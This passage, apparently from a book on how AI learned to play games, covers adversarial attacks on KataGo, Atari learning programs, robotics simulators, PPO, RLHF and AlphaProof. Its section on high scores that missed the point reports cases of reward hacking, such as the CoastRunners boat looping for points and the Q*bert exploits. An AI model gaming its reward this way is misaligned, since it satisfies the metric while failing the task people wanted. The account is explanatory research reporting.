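In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. Soon afterward, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version when that version used 4,096 rounds of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so each had to respond to the other's latest methods. They also built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, in case the weakness came from networks that examine the board in small patches.

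| Defence | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's or its replacement's search |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 rounds |
| Nine alternating rounds | 42% | 65,536 rounds |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 rounds |

The defences beat the attacks they had trained on, and some new attacks worked only when the program searched little. One new adversary won 81% of games against the version trained over nine rounds when that version used 512 rounds of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Still, none of the defences held against every newly trained opponent, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

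The newest KataGo version they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site was still announcing software updates a year later, so the program may now be less vulnerable to such attacks.

In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than any human player. People can no longer play the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in July 2026, he received a two-stone head start and won 2–1. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put the head start at about 17 points and reported that KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours for each game.

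He kept the positions simple and avoided fights rather than using the ring trick. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes a deciding game without violent middle-game battles, which he won by 11.5 points. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention the two stones he was given. The best player in the world needed those stones to win with good Go, but Pelrine could win with the ring trick even after giving the AI nine.

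### What an exact score guarantees

Every game KataGo played was scored exactly under its rules, and learning from those results made it stronger against the opponents it met. But training can only correct a misjudgement that affects the games a program plays. AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go contained perhaps 4 billion positions, out of some 10^170 possible ones, and the network has to generalise to the rest. If a program plays a copy of itself and neither tries to build rings of stones, neither loses by misjudging them, so the mistake doesn't show up in the results.

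Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit. The proof by Schaeffer's team gives a similar guarantee in checkers. KataGo has no such proof, and its search cannot replace one, because the network that misjudges the ring also selects which lines to examine.

Lack of practice against the trick does not fully explain KataGo's weakness. Amateurs learn to avoid the trick after a short explanation, but KataGo kept falling for variations after training on a great many examples. Wu had suggested that its convolutional network learned to judge whether a group was alive by a local rule that fails on large shapes. But the transformer lost too, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likeliest remaining cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strengths and blind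 spots, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, though it would take more computing.

### Whether cheap checking is enough

Chess and Go score almost identically on Wei's five properties, but programs overtook the best Go players nineteen years after they overtook the best chess players. How easy results are to check therefore cannot by itself determine when AI overtakes people.

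A defender of Wei's law can fairly reply that the law concerns how easily people can *train* an AI. Deep Blue's programmers built most of its knowledge by hand, so 1997 is the wrong date for chess. Programs that learned from scratch mastered chess and Go at about the same time. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, and after eight it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

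Backgammon weakens that answer. TD-Gammon learned to play at a world-class level 25 years before AlphaZero, although the result of a backgammon game is no more exact than that of a chess game. It could do so because backgammon's dice and smoother positions suited a small network with almost no search. For chess and Go, people first had to find a better way to combine search with learning, and they borrowed much of the learning part from image recognition, which had progressed without a simulator.

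Superhuman Go also had to wait for faster hardware. KataGo's training is far more efficient than AlphaZero's, and Wang and colleagues report that an early version overtook two older programs, one of them already superhuman, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip. Judging by the peak speeds of both machines, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed at least 20 years to do the same arithmetic. In chess, by contrast, better software could have made up for slow hardware.

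The methods that eventually worked in Go still depended on a perfect simulator, because Monte Carlo tree search needs thousands of scored endings for every move and AlphaGo's value network needed 30 million separate games. Once a suitable method existed, a single program could master three games in a day or two. In 1997, a forecaster who knew that Go had an exact score and was easy to simulate could reasonably have predicted that programs would eventually win, but could not have told from those facts alone whether it would take two years or twenty.

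## Atari and other video games: learning from the score

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, and its search used them to look ahead. In 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, showed that a neural network could learn to play video games without being given the rules, using only the screen, the joystick and the score, as a person trying an unfamiliar game would.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

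The games came from the Atari 2600, a home console launched in 1977. In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the games on an emulator, a program that reproduces an old machine closely enough to run its original software. At each step, a learning program receives the picture on the screen and any change in the score, then sends back one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). The console drew 60 frames a second and the emulator could run about 6,000, so a minute of computing gave up to 100 minutes of play. The emulator also avoided the wear that comes from having an agent operate a physical console.

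In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan (2018), who was working on robot learning, explained why video games appeal to researchers. The goal in every game is to get the highest score, so nobody has to design a reward and everyone uses the same one.

Bellemare's team chose most of the games at random, which made it harder to favour games that suited a particular method. Grace (2020) quotes the procedure in *Atari early*. The team started with Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari 2600 games and kept the 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and no adult theme, were not prototypes, and ran in the emulator. It then drew 50 of these at random. Those 50 and five games used for tuning make up nearly all of the 57 that became the standard test.

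### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's program was the *deep Q-network*, or DQN. Q(s, a) stands for the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. A program that knew Q for every action would simply choose the action with the highest value. DQN starts with poor estimates and corrects them after each action with a rule much older than DeepMind:

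Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum covers all actions a′ it could take next. The discount γ, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later points count for slightly less. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the program is playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It estimates that moving left is worth 10. It moves left, the ball hits a brick for 1 point, and its best next action looks worth 12. With future points discounted by a factor of 0.99, this suggests that moving left was worth 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the program raises its estimate from 10 to about 10.29. TD-Gammon had learned in a similar way, by moving each estimate towards the next.

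A game can produce far too many different screens to keep a table of Q values, so DeepMind estimated the values with a neural network of the kind that recognises pictures. Because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, the network took in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It produced one Q value per action, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared gap between each estimate and its corrected value.

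Earlier attempts to combine this rule with large networks had tended to be unstable, and DeepMind addressed this in two ways. Successive frames look almost alike, so the program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples from them. It also calculated the corrected values with an older copy of the network, replaced only occasionally, so that each adjustment to the network did not immediately change the values it was learning to predict.

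DeepMind also discarded the size of each score change. Some games award points in ones and others in hundreds, so the program counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a 10-point dot and a 1,600-point ghost therefore earned the same reward.

### Forty-nine games and 38 days of play

The 2013 version learned seven games. It beat earlier learning programs at six of them and a human expert at three. The version DeepMind published in Nature in 2015 learned 49 games without what Google DeepMind (2026) calls game-specific engineering. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch for each, so the network that played Breakout had not been trained on Pong.

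The human standard was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played without sound. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN scored at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games.

| Game | DQN's score | What the player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 2,539% | Keep a ball in play |
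| Breakout | 1,327% | Keep a ball in play |
| Pong | 132% | Return a ball past an opponent |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13% | Plan a route around the ghosts |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | Carry out a long sequence before scoring |

Andrey Kurenkov's 2018 essay in The Gradient, *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, described the pattern as strength at games of reflex and weakness at games that need reasoning or memory. The human tester was probably not among the best players. Grace found higher scores online for a few of the games, though those players may have had more than five minutes.

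DQN also needed far more practice. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play at normal speed, while the tester practiced for two hours. Even with that much training, Irpan noted, DQN's median score across the 57 games never reached the human level. Rainbow, a 2017 successor, reached it after 18 million frames, or 83 hours. The comparison leaves out everything the tester had learned before playing, but none of that came from the game itself.

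Simulation could also have helped during play. Irpan cites a 2014 experiment in which ordinary Monte Carlo tree search easily outscored DQN by testing moves in the emulator before making them. That is a very different achievement, because a person at the console cannot rewind the game, and the search ran far too slowly to play in real time.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge resisted

Montezuma's Revenge is no harder to score or simulate than Breakout, but it is much harder to learn because the first points come only when the player reaches a distant key. In a simplified version where the first reward requires exactly the right 20 actions in a row, a program picking at random from 18 actions each time would succeed with probability (1/18)^20, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10^25. At a billion attempts a second, success would take about 400 million years on average. DQN chose about 15 actions a second, so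 those 20 actions cover less than a second and a half of play. In the real game, many sequences reach the key, which improves the odds, but all of them take longer than that.

Until the first reward arrives, the update rule has nothing to learn from, because if r is zero and every estimate is close to zero, the corrected value is close to zero too. If the toy game gave a point for each correct action, the program could learn the actions one by one, at an average of 18 tries each, or about 360 in all. The score would be more frequent but no more exact. Wei called this frequent scoring continuous reward, and researchers call its absence *sparse reward*.

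People start a new game by guessing what its objects do, not by pressing buttons at random. They guess that they should fetch a key and avoid a skull. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much this matters by redrawing a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. Players needed more than 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with about two minutes for the original.

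### Go-Explore and Agent57

In 2018 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber announced Go-Explore, which made progress in Montezuma's Revenge by reloading saved games. It worked in four steps:

1. The program shrank each screen to a tiny, coarse picture and treated matching pictures as the same place.
2. It kept an archive of every place it had reached, with a saved copy of the game at that point.
3. It picked a place from the archive, usually one it had seldom visited, reloaded the game there and pressed buttons at random for a short time.
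4. It added any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

In the toy game, a program that could save its progress after every second correct action would need about 324 tries for each pair of actions, or 3,240 for all ten pairs. This assumes the program can recognise progress without a score. Go-Explore did this by treating arrival somewhere new as a sign of progress.

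The result was a fixed list of button presses, which would fail if the game's timing changed slightly. Ecoffet's team therefore trained a network to follow the best routes despite random delays. It averaged more than 43,000 points, about ten times the score of DeepMind's tester, and more than 650,000 when the team specified which features of the game mattered, such as rooms and keys. The method relied on reloading saved games, which few tasks outside software allow, but the team later built a version that learned to travel back to a chosen place by playing.

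DeepMind's Agent57, announced in March 2020, explored without reloading saved games. It gave itself a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it had met earlier in the same game or in its training as a whole. It also learned a range of playing styles, which differed in how much they favored new situations over points and in how far ahead they looked. A separate part of the program tracked which styles scored highest in each game and used them more often.

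Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. Grace judged that this probably met a milestone that researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 50% chance of being reached by 2026. Agent57 passed the baseline in Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run and the program has to work out which turns caused it.

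### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Two newer games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, added opponents, hidden information and much longer matches. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The programs that played them did not use search the way AlphaZero did. They read lists of units and their properties from the game software instead of processing screen images.

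DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first by imitating human games, then by playing against a league of other versions of itself. By late 2018 each version had the equivalent of up to 200 years of play. AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each, but on a single map and with only one of the game's three races. It also saw all visible units at once, while people have to move a camera. Komincz won a later game against a version that had to use the camera. In 2019 DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the public servers with all three races, a camera and tighter speed limits, and it ranked above 99.8% of active players.

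OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 entirely by playing against itself, getting the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice over ten months. Kurenkov reports that an earlier phase of its training used 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores. Each player makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, so OpenAI supplemented the final result with an interim score that rewarded things like gold and kills. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Both sides could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several extra units. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42.

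The restrictions make both wins narrower than Deep Blue's, since Kasparov played ordinary chess. They also show where learning still required too much practice. Each extra hero multiplies the possible line-ups, and a program that learns by repetition has to practise with all of them.

### High scores that missed the point

*Reward hacking* can happen without any error in the scoring. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

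Later programs found similar loopholes in Atari games. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues in Freiburg trained a program to play Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid to change its colours. After the first level, the program began hopping in an apparently random pattern. The game did not move on to the next level, the platforms started to blink, and the program collected nearly a million points. Another version lured an enemy into leaping off the pyramid after it. It lost a life but earned enough points to gain a new one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely.

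Both programs had been trained to score points, which was how the benchmark defined success, and the points they scored were real. Most players would recognise the aim of a boat race without looking at the score, but in Q\*bert it is debatable whether the exploit is a failure or excellent play.

CoastRunners could have rewarded only finishing the race, but a program that steers at random may never finish one. Irpan describes this as the basic dilemma in designing rewards. Frequent points make learning possible but also create more ways to score without doing the task. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one, with an interim reward based on the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to tip the red block over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

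The same thing can happen when a score is easy to compute but only approximates what people want. Irpan describes a Salesforce program that learned to write summaries that scored highly on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human summary. The program's summaries were full of broken sentences, and the company used another model. Wei's condition of low noise rules out such scores, but a requirement of exact scoring alone does not.

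Irpan thought programs got stuck in bad habits more often than they hacked their rewards. A simulated two-legged runner rewarded for speed might fall forward early in training, discover that a backflip is slightly faster, and end up travelling on its back. It could then get stuck there because learning to run would first make it slower.

### Games the program has never seen

DQN showed that one method could learn many games, but left open whether a program could play a new game without training from scratch. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often failed after changes much smaller than a switch to a new game. In 2017 researchers at the AI company Vicarious trained a network on Breakout, and its play collapsed when they raised the paddle slightly. OpenAI measured the effect in 2018 with CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its own levels. Even after training on 16,000 levels,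 agents did better on those levels than on new ones. A network can apparently earn a high score by learning what to do on particular screens, and the score gives it no separate reward for learning the game's rules.

An older line of research avoids this by supplying the rules. In *general game playing*, a program must play a game it has never seen, given a formal description of its rules. Plaat traces the idea to Barney Pell's 1992 Metagamer, which played chess-like games, and to competitions run from Stanford. He considers these programs more general than AlphaZero in one respect, because they work out from the description how to represent the board and moves, which AlphaZero's programmers did by hand for each game.

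Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that giving a program a perfect model of the game removes much of the problem. They propose games whose rules, rewards and available moves can change without warning. For example, rooks might start to move like bishops in the middle of a chess game. The agent would get a handful of demonstrations and no simulator to search in. In a harder version, an agent trained on chess would have to play poker.

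Togelius, who had once urged researchers to take up video games, made a related argument in 2026. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an account from his university's engineering school, sets out his view that each approach fails in its own way. Reinforcement learning masters one game and breaks when the colours change. Search needs a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at well-known ones often depend on software that people have written for that game. He had tested them on a benchmark that Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, built from arcade-style games, with a description language for quickly making new ones. "They absolutely suck. All of them," he said in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

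Models soon did much better on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Some of the games are kept hidden so that models cannot memorise them. People can solve all of the games. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By 24 July the best score was 30%, from Claude Opus 5, and by 2 September it was 99.95%, from GPT-6, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

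Those high scores depend on what a model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of such a change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed but made little progress on ARC-AGI-3. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

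| Model | Standard set-up | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard set-up compares models on equal terms, but it denies them the memory of why they made the last move, which human players have. Testing with the adapter therefore seems a fairer comparison with people. With it, the test cost $18,817 for GPT-6 Astra at the setting that scored 99.9%.

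GPT-6 Astra performed very differently from DQN. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games that give little reward along the way. ARC Prize found that the model turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This fits Yao's argument that thinking between actions is valuable.

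Skill at checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. Togelius regards programming as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback, which models have mastered through heavy training. That training may now help them play games they have never practised. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open model writes and runs Python code to work out each game. The evidence is only suggestive, because companies can also train models on ARC Prize's public games and on imitations of them.

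Togelius proposes a harder test than ARC-AGI-3. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that he wants one model to win the top 100 games on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The model must not have trained on any of them, and would have about as much time as a person needs, perhaps tens of hours a game. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, but many of the games in his test require a player to read a crowded three-dimensional scene and react within a fraction of a second.

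## From simulators to the real world

A game-playing program trains in the same environment in which it is later tested. Outside games, the training environment usually differs from the real world, but three things could still carry over. A trained network might apply its skill to something new. A training method might work on another problem with a fresh network. An organisation might reuse its software, its staff and their experience of running very large training jobs. Skills have carried over only with a lot of effort, but methods have carried over much more widely.

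### Universe

OpenAI's *Universe* (December 2016) describes a platform of about a thousand games, browser tasks and other programs, which an agent used as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a single agent would use its experience with these programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

Scoring was the first obstacle. OpenAI's Universe included 1,000 Flash games, small games that ran in a web browser, but only 100 of them came with a reward. An Atari emulator can read the score from the game's memory, but every Flash game stored its score in its own way. OpenAI trained a network to read the digits off the screen, because ordinary text-recognition software had trouble with odd fonts and moving backgrounds. Web pages have no score, so somebody has to write a test for each task, such as booking a particular flight.

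Universe also gave up some of the advantages of simulation. The programs did not wait for the agent, and over the public internet the agent's response came about 150 milliseconds after an event on the screen. Agents could still learn simple games. One learned Pong at four times the normal speed in an hour and won by 17 points in games to 21, while people lost by 11.

Browser tasks went worse. On some, trial and error failed in the way Karpathy and Yao later described, and OpenAI got results only by having the agent copy recordings of people. The company had promised that within weeks it would release a benchmark for transfer between tasks, but according to Yao, no such transfer followed.

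### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

OpenAI next tried to get a five-fingered robot hand to solve a real Rubik's cube after training only in simulation. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the simulated hand could solve the cube in July 2017, two months after the project began. A year later the real hand could only turn a plain block, and it did not solve the cube until October 2019. An existing algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the work in those two years was on holding and turning the cube.

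Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the world the *reality gap*. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, traces it to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrong estimates of quantities such as friction, and the calculation of smooth motion in small steps. A Rubik's cube is hard to simulate accurately because its 26 outer pieces rub against one another, the cube flexes slightly under pressure, and a slightly misaligned face blocks its neighbours.

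One remedy is *domain randomisation*, training in many simulators that are each inaccurate in a different way. If the friction of the fingers is 0.9 in every simulated attempt and 0.7 on the real hand, the network may have learned a grip that slips. If friction varies from 0.5 to 1.3 during training, the network has to find a grip that works across that range, which includes the real hand's friction. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to vision. A network trained on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

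Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured how much randomising the simulated images helps. They trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomisation, its average error was about 4 degrees on simulated images, but on real ones it was 129 degrees, roughly the same as random guessing. With randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

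Setting the ranges by hand is difficult, because wide ranges make the task too hard to learn and narrow ones leave out the real world. The team automated the job:

1. Training begins in one simulation, with values measured on the real hand.
2. From time to time, the system sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the network there.
3. If the network does well, the system widens the range a little. If it does badly, the system narrows it.
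4. Training continues on random combinations from the new ranges.

The effect was clearest on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A perfect score was 50 targets in a row.

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

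The first two networks look equally good in simulation, but one of them is nearly useless on the robot. Their exact simulator scores were therefore a poor guide to how well they would work on the robot.

On the cube itself, the best network succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts when the solution took 15 face rotations, and in 2 of 10 when it took 26, the most that any scramble requires. Those attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the shorter solution and none at the longer one. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they show that the hand could solve the cube only some of the time.

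Akkaya and colleagues think the network had partly learned to adapt. It had a memory, and in simulated tests its cube flips got faster over the first few successes as it adjusted to the hand. When the team wiped the network's memory or disabled one of the hand's joints, the flips slowed down and then recovered. The real hand also kept going when someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

Even so, changes to the hardware could make a trained network perform much worse. An earlier network had averaged about 19 successes with the block, but it averaged only 4 when the team later ran it on the modified set-up. Training for the cube took roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, which taught the hand to handle only that one object.

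### Drone racing

A drone-racing project did better with much less practice by correcting the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained the racing system, Swift, at the University of Zurich and described it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Pilots in this sport fly through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour, using video from a camera on the drone.

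Swift first practised for 50 minutes in a simulator on one workstation. The team then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded where its position estimates and movements differed from the simulation. They added these errors to the simulator and trained Swift further in the corrected version. In separate simulated tests with realistic noise, neither a rival network trained with randomised physics nor a conventional controller following a precomputed best route could finish a lap.

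Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's.

This is a lead over the best people at a physical task, within narrow limits. Swift's results came from one track, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed. It could not recover from a crash, though the human pilots often did, and it did not detect its opponent. Racing also suits a machine that learns by practice. The finishing order is unambiguous, and progress towards the next gate supplies a reward at every moment. A drone in flight touches only air, which is much easier to simulate than fingers constantly making and breaking contact with a cube.

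### Atari with a real joystick

John Carmack's company Keen Technologies did the opposite and took a solved game out of the simulator. *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (Carmack, 2025) describes a laptop learning in real time to play on a physical Atari console, using a camera pointed at the screen and motors that moved the joystick.

Reading the score was the hardest part. The company built several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction during the public demonstration. It dropped some games because the score was not always visible. Delay also caused problems. Carmack reports that most older learning algorithms got gradually worse as the delay grew, but many of the newer, more efficient ones failed because they relied on actions taking effect at once, as they do in a board game.

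He also doubted that skill carried over even between Atari games. When an agent learns one game, trains on others and then returns to the first, it plays almost at random, although it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. In one DeepMind experiment, a new game was harder for a network to learn after several others than it would have been from scratch.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, a paper Carmack and Sutton co-wrote, rebuilt the machine so that others could copy it for under $1,000. They solved the scoring problem by putting the exact score back. A small display runs the game on an emulator and shows the reward as a printed-looking square code next to the picture, which a camera can read without mistakes. The agent learned six games, with five and a half hours of practice for each run. The runs took 145 hours in total and nobody had to step in. (Earlier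 versions had shaken screws loose, worn out plastic gears and damaged the joystick.)

The team then moved each trained network to a second robot of the same design, and play got worse in all six games. In Pong, the network moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The differences between the two robots were enough to throw off its timing, so moving a network from a simulator to a real robot would presumably hurt its play more. In the two games where the team let the network keep learning on the second robot, its play improved.

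### From game training to language models

The methods could last even if none of these skills did. *Policy-gradient* methods, for example, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The program plays, then makes the actions it took more likely if the result was good and less likely if it was bad. DeepMind used such a method to improve an early version of AlphaGo by having it play itself. This kind of training is noisy, because one lucky game can teach the network bad habits, which then affect the games it learns from next.

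In 2017 John Schulman and others at OpenAI published *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which limits how far each batch of experience can push. They tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. For each action, training increases the quantity

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the outcome was than expected, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any r above 1.2 with 1.2 and any r below 0.8 with 0.8. Suppose the program moved left with probability 0.20 and did better than expected, so A is 2. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes r equal to 1.5, so rA would be 3.0 without the limit. With the limit it is 2.4, the same as at a probability of 0.24. Raising the probability past 0.24 therefore doesn't increase this value until the program has data from new games.

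OpenAI used PPO for Dota 2 and for the robot hand, and the Zurich team used it for Swift. PPO's formula doesn't refer to games, so it can also be applied to a language model. The situation is then the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward can come at the end of the answer, though language did not come with one.

In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind found a substitute for a reward written in code, again using Atari games and simulated robots. One task was to make a simulated figure do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip.

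In 2019 OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-2 with PPO, adding a penalty for drifting too far from normal text. One night a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people had rated worst, which was sexually explicit. Samuel had noted the same hazard in checkers sixty years earlier, when he set the sign of his piece count by hand.

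By early 2022 OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method. Research on Atari games did therefore contribute to chatbots, but its role is easy to overstate. The model had already learned to write from human text, and the step derived from games mostly taught it to do what the user asked. In 2023 researchers at Stanford showed that a model could learn from the same comparisons by a simpler calculation, without trial and error, so the method from games came first but was probably not the only one that would have worked.

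Exact scores returned with *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI previewed one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. In training, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, scoring it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. DeepSeek trained an experimental version on such checks without human worked solutions, and its score on a hard American school competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

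The check covers only the answer, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning earns full reward. Every token in a successful attempt also shares the credit, including the useless ones, which is the credit assignment problem Minsky described. A large number of attempts makes up for much of this, as it did in Go.

### AlphaProof

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, which is better than having an answer key. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or program starts from a statement and applies small steps called tactics. Lean works out what remains to be proved after each tactic, and finally checks that the whole proof is valid. It is a perfect simulator with an exact score, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treated it as one in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Their program, AlphaProof, follows the design of AlphaZero,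 with a network that suggests tactics and estimates how many are still needed, and a tree search that tries them. A proof loses one point for each tactic, so short proofs score best.

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but each theorem is a different starting position, and mathematicians had written few theorems in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones, often in several versions. Even an inaccurate translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it. The translation took about as much computing as the training.

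Silver and Sutton counted a hundred thousand human proofs and a hundred million generated ones, while Hubert and colleagues count 300,000 single steps from human proofs and the 80 million problems. Hubert and colleagues also describe an earlier stage, missing from the shorter account, in which the network was trained on 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text. AlphaZero's closest descendant in mathematics therefore started from human writing rather than from random play, as AlphaZero had.

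At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, during which it trained on many thousands of variations of the problem. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 33% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with 360,000 times as much computing.

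Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem. When human experts judged DeepMind's translator on 50 Olympiad problems, it got 60% right on a single try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. People translated the problems for the 2024 competition. AlphaProof was also weakest in combinatorics, where it solved neither of that year's problems.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. On this contest at least, models trained on a wide range of text, with less exact checking, had overtaken the more direct descendant of the game programs. Machine-checked proofs have since become common in AI's 2026 results on open problems, so the two approaches have partly merged.

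### What the laboratories kept

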